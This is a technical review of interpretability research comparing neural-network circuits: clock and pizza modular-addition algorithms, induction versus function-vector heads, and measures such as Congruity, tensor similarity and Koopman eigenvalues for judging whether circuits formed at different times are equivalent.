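| 8 + 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 9 + 3 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The pizza algorithm fails on 9 + 3 because the two points are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. With $p=59$, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Real networks compensate by using several circles with different values of $k$, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. In a pizza network, keeping only one circle reduced accuracy to 32.8%, while keeping three gave 91.4%. A clock network with three circles was still 100% accurate.

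Zhong and colleagues distinguished the algorithms with two measurements. The first compares how sensitive a logit is to each of the two inputs. The pizza algorithm treats the inputs symmetrically, and the two sensitivities were 99% similar in a pizza network but 33% similar in a clock network. The second, distance irrelevance, measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same $a-b$. It was 0.17 in the pizza network and 0.85 in the clock network.

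The architecture strongly influenced which algorithm a network learned. The researchers mixed each network's learned attention with constant attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly learned attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, and those with mostly constant attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm, with a sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to learn the clock algorithm. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms, using some circles for one and some for the other. This pattern covers only a minority of the solutions, because the numbers formed circles in just 34% of the successful one-layer networks and lay along lines or more complicated curves in the rest.

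### Is there one algorithm behind both?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that, when described more abstractly, clocks, pizzas and ordinary multilayer perceptrons all carry out the same procedure, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem can be used to identify a number from its remainders. Several numbers between 0 and 90 leave remainder 3 after division by 7, and several leave remainder 10 after division by 13, but only the number 10 leaves both remainders.

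A neuron can give this kind of clue if its response rises and falls regularly as the answer goes around the circle. On a clock face, a neuron whose response peaks four times per lap responds equally to 0, 3, 6 and 9, the multiples of 3. If it peaks five times per lap, it responds most strongly to 0, then to 5 and 7, then to 2 and 10. These numbers don't share a remainder, but the response still narrows down the answer. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of numbers an approximate coset.

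Adding the neurons' responses widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. If each neuron has a maximum response of 1, the right answer, 0, scores 2 in total, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 3 and 9, score 1. With the second neuron alone, the highest-scoring wrong answers would have scored 0.87, compared with 1 for the right answer. The researchers proved that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of $p$ is enough to separate the right answer from the rest with high probability. The number of frequencies that trained networks used also grew roughly logarithmically with $p$.

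They tested the account on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. When they replaced neurons' responses with fitted sine waves, the networks usually kept their accuracy. The simple description fitted first-layer neurons well. In the later layers of transformers, the fit also needed terms that depend directly on $a+b$, so the low-level computations differ somewhat between architectures.

This doesn't refute the distinction between clocks and pizzas. McCracken and colleagues accept that very different circuits can compute the features their algorithm uses, much as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. The disagreement is about which level of description to use when judging whether the mechanisms are the same.

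The abstract account predicts how many frequencies a network will need, but not which sums will fail if someone removes all but one circle. With only one circle left, a pizza network fails for particular values of $a-b$, while a clock network's accuracy doesn't depend on $a-b$. Predicting the effects of an intervention therefore requires the more detailed description.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked the MLP's output on every input to verify that it doubles the angle in the pizza algorithm, but did not establish how the MLP does this. Two networks that use the pizza algorithm could in principle differ at that step.

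### Induction heads that become something else

In language models, a head can also change its function during training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which encode the task that examples in a prompt demonstrate. Given the prompt "hot, cold; tall, short; early", a function-vector head would contribute something like "give the opposite". The next word, "late", doesn't appear in the prompt, so copying alone could not produce it.

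Yin and Steinhardt identified these heads by their causal effect. They averaged a head's output over many prompts for one task, then inserted the average into prompts whose example answers they had shuffled. Shuffling makes the examples uninformative, so if the insertion favours the right answer, the head's output must contain information about the task. Using a head's average output $\bar a$, the corrupted prompt $\tilde p$ and the model's output $f$ for the right answer $y$, the score is

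$$S_{\text{FV}} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from Pythia, four from GPT-2 and one from Llama 2. In each model, they took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. The lack of overlap means little in the smallest models, since 2% of the 48 heads in Pythia 70M is a single head. But the two scores were related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly high by function-vector score.

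This relationship had probably distorted earlier ablation results. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest induction heads, the models became worse at learning from ten examples in the prompt, but some of those heads also carried function vectors. The researchers therefore repeated the ablations, sparing the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads and vice versa.

| Heads removed | Heads spared | Effect on learning from examples |
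|---|---|---|
| Induction | Top function-vector heads | Small; similar to removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters |
| Function-vector | Top induction heads | Large, and larger in bigger models |

This challenges the 2022 hypothesis by Olsson and colleagues that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning. Part of the disagreement comes from how in-context learning is measured. The 2022 measure was the difference in loss between early and late tokens, and by that measure induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. The two types of head contribute to different abilities that researchers had both called in-context learning.

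In the Pythia models, function-vector scores began to rise gradually only around step 16,000, after induction heads had appeared near step 1,000. Many heads that finished as strong function-vector heads had scored highly on induction early in training, some as highly as the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores later fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. In the turnover seen in other Pythia circuits, one head takes over another's function, whereas here the same head acquires a new one.

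Yin and Steinhardt propose two explanations. Induction may help some heads learn a more effective way to use examples, after which they stop performing induction. Or the heads may combine induction with another function, and their induction scores may fall because their attention has to serve several purposes. The ablations are evidence against the second explanation, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still did substantial damage. But the first doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never scored highly on induction. Suppressing induction heads during training would help decide between the explanations. If induction is a necessary step, function-vector heads should then form later or not at all.

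### Similar number representations with different structure

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found that models of very different types can share a feature even though only some have the structure it seems to indicate. They studied how language models represent the numbers 0 to 999. The vectors for these numbers contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. These patterns appear as spikes in a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence down into regular waves.

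The spikes suggest that a model groups numbers by their last digit or by whether they are even. To check, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the last digit from each number's vector. The table shows the classifier's performance as Cohen's kappa, where 0 again means chance.

| System, all using the same 10 billion tokens of text | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10? | Kappa for the last digit |
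|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 0.85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network | Yes | 0.78 |
| word2vec, an older method for representing words | Yes | 0.29 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | Yes | About 0 |
| Frequency of each number in the text, with no model | Yes | About 0 |

The LSTM's spikes were even larger than the transformer's. A spike shows that the groups' average vectors differ, but the vectors within each group may be so spread out that the groups overlap. For example, a network could represent each number $n$ from 0 to 9 as $B\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$, plus 1 if $n$ is odd. If $B=0.1$, the even numbers lie between 0 and 0.4 and the odd ones between 1 and 1.4, so one threshold separates them. If $B=1$, the even numbers lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the odd ones at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the best threshold is right only 60% of the time. The averages differ by 1 in both cases,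 and the spike is the same size.

Changing the training text separated the two properties within a single architecture. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random one, drawn in proportion to how common each number was, a transformer still developed the spikes, but the classifier performed only at chance. Exchanging the numbers between passages reduced kappa from 0.85 to 0.29. The frequencies of numbers are therefore enough to produce the spikes, while the separable groups depend largely on which words and other numbers appear nearby. This difference also seems to affect how models learn arithmetic, because a model trained on the original text later learned addition much faster than one trained on the randomised text.

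Models can also acquire the separable groups from addition alone. The researchers' tokeniser splits a nine-digit number into three three-digit tokens. To produce each token of the answer, the model has to add two three-digit numbers and any carry, then keep the remainder after division by 1,000. This leads it to group numbers by their remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When every number fitted into one token, the model didn't need to compute a remainder, and its representations varied with the seed and the training algorithm.

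Here, different training histories lead to similarly structured representations, which supports the view that a circuit's history is evidence about its identity and not part of it. But similar representations don't imply the same computation. Two models whose representations of numbers are equally separable could still add the numbers by different procedures.

### Would timing have revealed the differences?

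The table lists the measurement that exposed the difference in each case and what timing could have added.

| Case | What exposed the difference | Could timing have done so? |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing heads in GPT-2 and Pythia | Which name the head attends to, and its effect on the answer | Not with a general copy-suppression score |
| Clock and pizza | Dependence on $a-b$, and sensitivity to each input | Unknown |
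| Induction and function-vector heads | Inserting average outputs, and ablations that spared the other type | Not at onset, but later in training |
| Number representations | A linear classifier | Not in the transformer |

Tigges and colleagues measured the suppressing heads' trajectories only in Pythia, and Merullo and colleagues studied only finished models. A comparison of trajectories could easily have missed the contrast, because the score used for Pythia measures how much of a head's effect on ordinary web text comes from copy suppression. A head that demotes "Mary" could score as highly as one that demotes "John". Tracking a head's effect on the IOI answer during training would show the difference through the sign of the effect, but that sign is already visible in the finished model.

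In the number study, the spikes and the separable groups grew smoothly together as the transformer trained. Results from the LSTM and the altered texts show that the spikes don't measure the useful structure, though the transformer's curves alone could suggest that they do.

Trajectories help most with the function-vector heads. Early induction scores didn't distinguish the heads that would change function from those that wouldn't, so their emergence times as induction heads would have suggested a single mechanism. Their later trajectories diverged, but the researchers could see the new function only because they also tracked a second score. A head that changed function therefore has two emergence times, roughly 15,000 steps apart, depending on which function a researcher measures.

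Zhong and colleagues found that a network with full attention showed a pizza-like pattern early in training, which gradually disappeared, though they did not compare learning curves for clocks and pizzas. If a network can pass through one algorithm on its way to another, its accuracy may not rise at the same time as its final mechanism forms. McCracken and colleagues studied simpler networks, one-layer MLPs, which learn nearly all the possible frequencies if each number has its own separate input, but only a few if the network also learns how to represent the numbers. They don't know why, or whether the two kinds of network develop very differently during training.

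A fair comparison of clocks and pizzas would need both algorithms to arise under the same settings, because a difference in timing might otherwise come from the amount of attention or the network's width. Such a comparison may be possible, since Zhong and colleagues found a pizza in a wide transformer with ordinary attention after several attempts. Researchers could train many seeds of that model, classify the finished networks by their dependence on $a-b$, and check whether the two groups learned the task at different times.

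## How can early and late circuits be compared directly?

Researchers could distinguish the Clock and Pizza algorithms because they knew how both worked and therefore what to measure. They often don't fully understand either mechanism when comparing an early circuit in one language model with a late circuit in another. They can still compare the circuits' connections, the models' internal representations, the functions the weights compute, or how the weights moved during training. None of these comparisons requires the circuits to have emerged at the same time.

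### Overlap between circuit graphs

The simplest comparison lists the connections in each circuit and counts the shared ones. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 55, their index is 55/145, or 0.38. Circuits from repeated searches of a single model can overlap this little. In Pythia 1.4B, Bayat Makou and colleagues found a mean index of 0.385 between circuits extracted with different samples of equally common tokens. The index was only slightly lower, at 0.366, between circuits extracted with tokens of different frequency. Only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three extractions for a given frequency, yet each circuit did about as well on the other extractions' test prompts as on its own.

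The overlap also depended on the model and the search method. In Pythia 70M, repeated extractions had an index of 0.795, so an index of 0.5 would be unusually low in that model but unusually high in the 1.4B model. Switching to a gradient-based search gave circuits that overlapped with the originals by only 0.28 to 0.60. A difference in size also lowers the index. If an early circuit has 200 connections and a late one consists of 100 of those connections, the index is only 0.5, even though the early circuit contains all of the late one.

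Head overlap can also make two circuits look too similar, because they could connect the same heads differently. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component, including connections that the search discarded. In Pythia 1.4B, this practice raised the accuracy of the connections common to all token frequencies by 85 percentage points, compared with keeping only the selected connections.

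*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that a single circuit can also merge several mechanisms if it is averaged over examples that the model solves in different ways. The paper groups the examples first and extracts a circuit for each group. In one of its tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for three-operand problems also handled two-operand problems, but the circuit for two-operand problems handled only those. Transfer between circuits therefore has to be tested in both directions.

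All these problems arise within one model. Overlap between separately trained models is undefined until someone decides which head in one corresponds to which head in the other, and that correspondence is much of what the comparison is meant to establish.

Swapping activations is more informative than counting connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the residual stream at the last token of one prompt and inserted it into a run on another prompt, whose tokens had a different frequency. In models with 160M parameters or more, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts had equally common tokens. Later layers could evidently use activations from either kind of prompt. Applying this test between separately trained models would require translating the activations first, because models trained from different seeds can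 represent the same information in different directions.

### Can representations tell two models apart?

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare models without matching heads. Their measure, Congruity, requires two models, a set of prompts, and a list of components in each model that don't matter for the task, but no description of either mechanism.

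The idea is that changing an irrelevant component gives a new version of the model with the same mechanism. These variants show how much representations can differ when the mechanism stays the same. If models A and B share a mechanism, a variant of A should be no closer to other variants of A than to variants of B. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Make two variants of A and two of B by altering components outside the circuits.
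2. Run all of them on the same prompts and record their hidden representations.
3. Measure the distance between two sets of representations by how badly a linear map predicts each from the other. This ignores the order of the neurons and allows for models of different widths.
4. Check whether one variant of A is at least as close to the other variant of A as to a variant of B. Do the same with A and B exchanged.
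5. Repeat for many rounds.

If $p_A$ is the share of rounds in which the variant of A is closer to its own kind, and $p_B$ is the same for B, the score is

$$\text{Congruity} = 1 - |p_A + p_B - 1|$$

These invented results show how it behaves:

| Situation | $p_A$ | $p_B$ | Congruity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models can't be told apart | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| They usually can | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| They always can | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
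| A's variants form a tight cluster, with B's scattered around it | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The last row is a false positive. Every variant of A is close to the other variants of A, while every variant of B is closer to A's cluster than to any other variant of B. The two groups are easy to tell apart, but the score is perfect because the two shares add up to 1. This might happen when one model has many more unused heads to alter than the other. Reporting $p_A$ and $p_B$ separately would reveal the problem.

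Using few rounds causes the opposite error, because any chance imbalance lowers the score. If two models were indistinguishable and all comparisons were independent, the average score would be 0.82 with ten rounds and 0.94 with a hundred.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the measure on a task with known solutions, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand and converted them into transformers. Four solutions sort the list first, and one of these then checks whether the differences between neighbours are all equal. The other two look for duplicates by counting. For each solution, they trained 100 variants with two to six layers to preserve its causal structure. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate.

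The average score was 0.43 among variants of the sorting solution and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions, so the measure detected similar solutions as well as identical ones. If the 0.43 includes each variant's comparison with itself, which would score close to 1, then different sorting variants averaged only about 0.24.

The researchers then applied Congruity to indirect-object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of unused heads with their outputs on a prompt with the two names swapped. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Pythia models of very different sizes therefore had representations about as similar as those of ablated versions of a single model. This fits the finding by Tigges and colleagues that these models share an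 algorithm.

The low score between families is harder to interpret because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training text, tokeniser and the way they represent position, any of which could separate their representations. Sun and Toneva treat the two GPT-2 models as having the same circuit, although the suppressing head helps in GPT-2 Medium, as it does in Pythia, and hurts in GPT-2 Small. If Congruity were sensitive to that difference, GPT-2 Medium should resemble Pythia more than GPT-2 Small does. The evidence for this is mixed, since the two unexpectedly high scores between families were for Pythia 160M with GPT-2 Medium and Pythia 410M with GPT-2 Small. A useful control would be to compare the families on a task they are known to solve in the same way. If the score were still 0.13, it would reflect something other than the mechanism.

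How the variants are made determines how similar two models must be to count as equivalent. Heavier alterations spread the variants further apart, so more pairs of models count as equivalent, and Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the level of description depends entirely on this choice. They also prove that some restriction on the variants is necessary, since without one any two models with the same outputs would count as equivalent. The calibration doesn't settle how to make variants for language models, because it used separately trained networks, whereas the language models' variants were ablated copies. Another risk is that two redundant heads may both end up on the list of irrelevant components, even though removing them together would break the circuit.

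A middling score is weak evidence. Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2's representations during ordinary next-word prediction with those of its part-of-speech labelling circuit, and the score was 0.48.

For an early and a late circuit, the theory behind the measure adds a condition. Sun and Toneva prove an upper bound on the distance between two interpretations:

$$d_{\text{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + \Delta + \text{error terms}$$

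Here $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure the spread of each mechanism's possible implementations, $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the two models' representations, and $\Delta$ is the largest difference between their outputs on the task. If one circuit has formed and the other hasn't, $\Delta$ is large and the bound is almost useless. The comparison therefore makes sense only once both models do the task about equally well.

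### Comparing functions through their weights

Congruity depends on the chosen prompts. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose a measure that needs no prompts at all. Tensor similarity takes only the weights of two models, but the models must be built so that their outputs are polynomials of their inputs. A layer of this kind computes

$$D\,(Lx \odot Rx)$$

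where $L$, $R$ and $D$ are weight matrices and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Attention needs a similar change, with a product of two linear patterns in place of the usual normalised weights.

The coefficients of such a polynomial form an array called a tensor. Tensor similarity is the cosine of the angle between the tensors of two models:

$$\text{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\langle A \,|\, M \,|\, B \rangle}{\|A\|_M\,\|B\|_M}$$

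The result lies between −1 and 1. The matrix $M$ removes differences in the weights that have no effect on the function, and sets how much each remaining difference counts. With the $M$ used in the paper, the numerator equals the average product of the two models' outputs over inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The computation goes layer by layer without writing out the full tensor, which would be enormous for a deep model.

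For example, suppose a network has two hidden units, one computing $x_1^2$ and the other $x_2^2$, and outputs their sum. Swapping the two units changes the first-layer weights from (1, 0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1, 0). The ordinary cosine similarity between these weights is 0, but both networks compute $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, so their tensor similarity is 1. A network that computes only $x_1^2$ has a tensor similarity of 0.82 with either.

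The similarity equals 1 if and only if one model's output is always a positive multiple of the other's. Scaling the whole output doesn't affect the similarity, so it is well suited to comparing circuits at different strengths.

The guarantee covers only the function, though, not the steps that compute it. For example, one two-layer network could square $x_1$ and $x_2$ and then multiply the results, while another could multiply $x_1$ by $x_2$ and then square the product. Both compute $x_1^2 x_2^2$, so their similarity is exactly 1, but only the first has a hidden unit that depends on $x_1$ alone, which activation patching would easily find. Tensor similarity is thus a very strict test of input-output behaviour, but showing a shared mechanism would require applying it to the parts of each model as well. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues name this as the next step. To compare parts of separately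 trained models, researchers would first have to align the parts' inputs and outputs, which, unlike pixels or tokens, have no common meaning across models.

The experiments used the measure to track individual models through training. One, a one-layer network learning modular addition, fitted its training examples immediately, but its accuracy on new sums jumped from chance to perfect much later, a delay known as grokking. The similarities between checkpoints formed three blocks, corresponding to the initial network, the memorising network and the final solution. The network kept reorganising after the jump in accuracy, and the frequencies it used settled only near the end of training. Two models that have just reached perfect accuracy may therefore not yet have their final mechanisms.

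The researchers also trained a two-layer language model and saved 101 checkpoints. Comparing outputs or raw weights separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several periods with sharp transitions between them. The paper doesn't link these periods to particular circuits.

An image experiment addresses timing more directly. The researchers trained a network to recognise house-number digits, added the digit 9 last, and later removed it from the training data. They compared only the part of the tensor that produces the answer "9". By this measure, the network after the removal grouped with the network from before it had seen a 9, although the two were far apart in training. The measure can therefore detect similar states at different times, at least within one run.

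Using all possible inputs has a drawback as well as a benefit. In another experiment, the network learned to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a contrast of only 0.09 between checkpoints before and after this change, while tensor similarity gave 0.24. But comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62. If a researcher already knows which inputs matter, as with repeated sequences for induction, testing on those inputs may be more sensitive.

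Pythia and GPT-2 don't have the required architecture, so nobody can apply tensor similarity to their circuits directly. Researchers would have to train new models and check that the circuits of interest form in them.

### Does a slower run count as equivalent?

A different approach compares the course of training and leaves the finished networks aside. Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, treat training as a rule $T$ that turns the weights at one step into the weights at the next. Two runs with rules $T_1$ and $T_2$ are conjugate if an invertible map $h$ satisfies

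$$h(T_1(x)) = T_2(h(x))$$

Translating the weights with $h$ and then training for one step must give the same result as training first and then translating. Since $h$ can renumber neurons, the numbering doesn't matter.

Searching for $h$ directly is rarely practical, so the researchers use the Koopman operator. It describes how quantities measured on the weights change from step to step, and it is linear even when training itself is not. Any such quantity $g$ then evolves as a sum of simple patterns:

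$$g(x_t) = \sum_i \lambda_i^t\, \phi_i(x_0)\, v_i$$

Each step multiplies pattern $v_i$ by its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and $\phi_i(x_0)$ sets the pattern's initial strength. An eigenvalue of 0.9 means the pattern shrinks by 10% per step, one above 1 means it grows, and a complex one means it oscillates. Two runs that settle towards a stable end point are conjugate exactly when they have the same eigenvalues.

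The researchers record the weights between the last hidden layer and the output at every step. They repeat each run from ten very slightly different starting points, fit a linear operator that predicts each snapshot from earlier ones, and keep its ten leading eigenvalues. They then compare two runs by the Wasserstein distance between their eigenvalues, which measures how far one set has to move to match the other.

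Whether a slower run counts as equivalent depends on the kind of slowness. If a run follows the same path but takes $c$ times as many steps, a pattern that used to shrink as $\lambda^t$ now shrinks as $\lambda^{t/c}$. Its eigenvalue is therefore $\lambda^{1/c}$. Here is an invented run with two patterns:

| Run | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio of their logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
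| Original | 0.900 | 0.500 | 6.58 |
| Half the speed | 0.949 | 0.707 | 6.58 |
| A quarter of the speed | 0.974 | 0.841 | 6.58 |
| Waits 500 steps, then runs at the original speed | 0.900 | 0.500 | 6.58 |

The eigenvalue test distinguishes the slowed runs from the original, but it matches the delayed run to the original if the researcher fits the operator to the steps after the wait. Redman, Fonoberova and colleagues (2022) confirmed a small version of this in *Algorithmic (Semi-)Conjugacy via Koopman Operator Theory*, where two algorithms whose outputs were the same apart from a shift had largely overlapping eigenvalues. In the terms Aoyama and colleagues use for induction heads, the test detects a change in the curve's slope but not a shift in the curve.

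The strictness comes from requiring $h$ to be smooth. The map $h(x)=\sqrt{x}$ turns a positive quantity that shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step into one that shrinks by a factor of 0.949, so the original and half-speed runs are conjugate if $h$ only has to be continuous. Topological equivalence is an even looser standard. As *Let's do the time-warp-attend* (2023) defines it, the map has to carry whole trajectories onto whole trajectories and preserve the order of events but not their timing, so a uniformly slower run always passes. A researcher could apply that idea to measured eigenvalues by comparing the ratios in the last column of the table, which slowing doesn't change.

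Chance delays are easier to handle in theory. In the model with three interacting parts, halving the starting values more than doubled the time before the loss fell. Both runs followed the same equation from different starting points, so they have the same eigenvalues. Eigenvalues fitted to data could still differ if the window for one run covered the plateau and the window for the other covered the fall.

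A change in learning rate, however, alters the eigenvalues. Close to a minimum, plain gradient descent has $\lambda = 1 - \eta k$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $k$ is the curvature of the loss. Multiplying the learning rate by 0.3, as happens from the 70M to the 410M Pythia model, would turn an eigenvalue of 0.90 into 0.97 even if nothing else changed. The theory also assumes a fixed rule $T$, but $T$ changes at every step during warm-up.

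The published results show that a distance can be hard to interpret. Redman and colleagues trained small digit-recognition networks with 5, 10 or 40 hidden units and concluded that the narrowest learned differently from the widest. They checked this by randomly swapping matched eigenvalues between the two sets. The distance was at least as large as the real one in 55% of the shuffles, so this check found no significant difference. Networks with 40 units trained from different seeds were typically about as far apart as 10-unit networks were from 40-unit ones. They also found a clear difference between LeNet and ResNet-20 and attributed it to architecture, but the two networks were trained on different image collections.

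The grokking result in *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* is less vulnerable to the problem of speed. The paper compares transformers that grokked modular addition with transformers that were kept from grokking by a constraint on the size of their weights. In the first 100 steps, the constrained networks had a pair of eigenvalues of magnitude 1, while the unconstrained networks had a pair of magnitude greater than 1. Uniform slowing can't explain this difference, because slowing by a factor of $c$ raises each eigenvalue to the power $1/c$, which leaves a magnitude of 1 at 1 and a magnitude above 1 still above 1. The difference remained in a control in the appendix, which compared 200 steps of constrained training with 100 steps of unconstrained training so that the losses were more similar.

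Two networks can have identical eigenvalues without having learned the same thing. If someone swapped the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout the training data, along with the two output units' starting weights, training would follow the same course with the two outputs swapped. The eigenvalues would match even though the networks gave opposite answers. The measure also describes the whole network's output weights rather than one circuit, and it requires a snapshot at every training step, which the public Pythia checkpoints don't provide.

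Later research has mostly used Koopman methods for other purposes. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) fits an operator to the changes between layers as a trained model processes text, and the related work it describes follows words through a sequence or examines a model before training. The review *Koopman operator theory* (2026) still presents the 2024 method as the framework for identifying equivalent training runs.

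### A protocol for an early and a late circuit

Of the three methods, only Congruity can be applied to ordinary language models with public checkpoints, and it doesn't explain what the models do. Comparing an early and a late circuit would therefore still depend mainly on interventions. Researchers should decide whether the circuits match before explaining the gap, so that a convenient explanation doesn't influence their judgement.

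The researcher should first match the circuits by stage of formation. If one model's induction score reaches half its final height at step 1,000 and the other's at step 4,000, comparing both at step 2,000 sets a nearly complete circuit against one that has barely begun to form. Aligning the models by token-weighted updates would match only their expected emergence times. The researcher should instead compare them at the checkpoints where each score reaches, say, 10%, 50% and 90% of its own peak, and again at the end of training, since heads can change their functions after a circuit has formed. The models should also perform the task about equally well at the matched checkpoints, because otherwise a difference between the circuits may only mean that one is weaker.

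Next, the researcher runs the same ablations on the same prompts in both models. The ablations should be ones for which the candidate mechanisms predict different results. For induction, they might include these:

| Intervention | If the circuit uses previous-token labels | If it finds a position and shifts it by one |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the previous-token heads and let later attention change | Prefix matching collapses | Little change |
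| Remove earlier-layer heads that attend to previous copies of the current token | Little change | Prefix matching collapses |
| Replace the previous-token label at the target position with a label from another text | Attention leaves the target | Little change |

Each result needs a baseline from several seeds of each model. If removing previous-token heads lowers prefix matching by 60% to 90% across seeds of the early model, a 70% drop in the late model is not evidence that the two models differ. Backup heads can hide the effect of removing a single head, so removing heads in groups as well as individually is useful.

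Circuits that behave the same under ablation could still be wired differently, so the third step is to test the connections. Path patching can show whether the previous-token head affects the prediction through the induction head's keys or by another route. The weights provide a second check. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how strongly the output of earlier previous-token heads feeds into the keys of later heads. The link was stronger for heads with the induction pattern than for other heads in the same layers. Such measurements compare relations between heads, so the heads don't need to have the same numbers or positions in both models. A researcher who uses an automated search needs several extractions from each model and should count only the connections that appear in most of them. Congruity can serve as an additional check, with a pair of models known to differ as a control.

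The next step is to check whether the models' configurations predict the gap in timing. Two sets of models trained by Aoyama and colleagues would make a good test. Both have a context size of 1,024, but one set has a batch size of 512 and the other 16. The small-batch models took about 4.0 times as many updates to form induction heads, and the fitted law predicts 3.6 times as many. Configuration therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks because the researchers included models with these settings when they fitted the law.

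If the ablations and wiring match but the configuration leaves much of the timing gap unexplained, that is a reason to train more seeds or use clamping to look for a slow subcircuit, but it isn't enough to overturn the direct evidence. If the ablations differ, the circuits differ at the level those ablations test, even if the configuration predicts the gap perfectly.

No published study appears to have applied Congruity, tensor similarity or Koopman analysis to circuits chosen because they emerged at different times. Sun and Toneva compared finished models, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared checkpoints within a run, and Redman and colleagues compared the training of whole networks. The batch-size pair would be a convenient place to start, because Aoyama and colleagues have already trained three seeds of both configurations.
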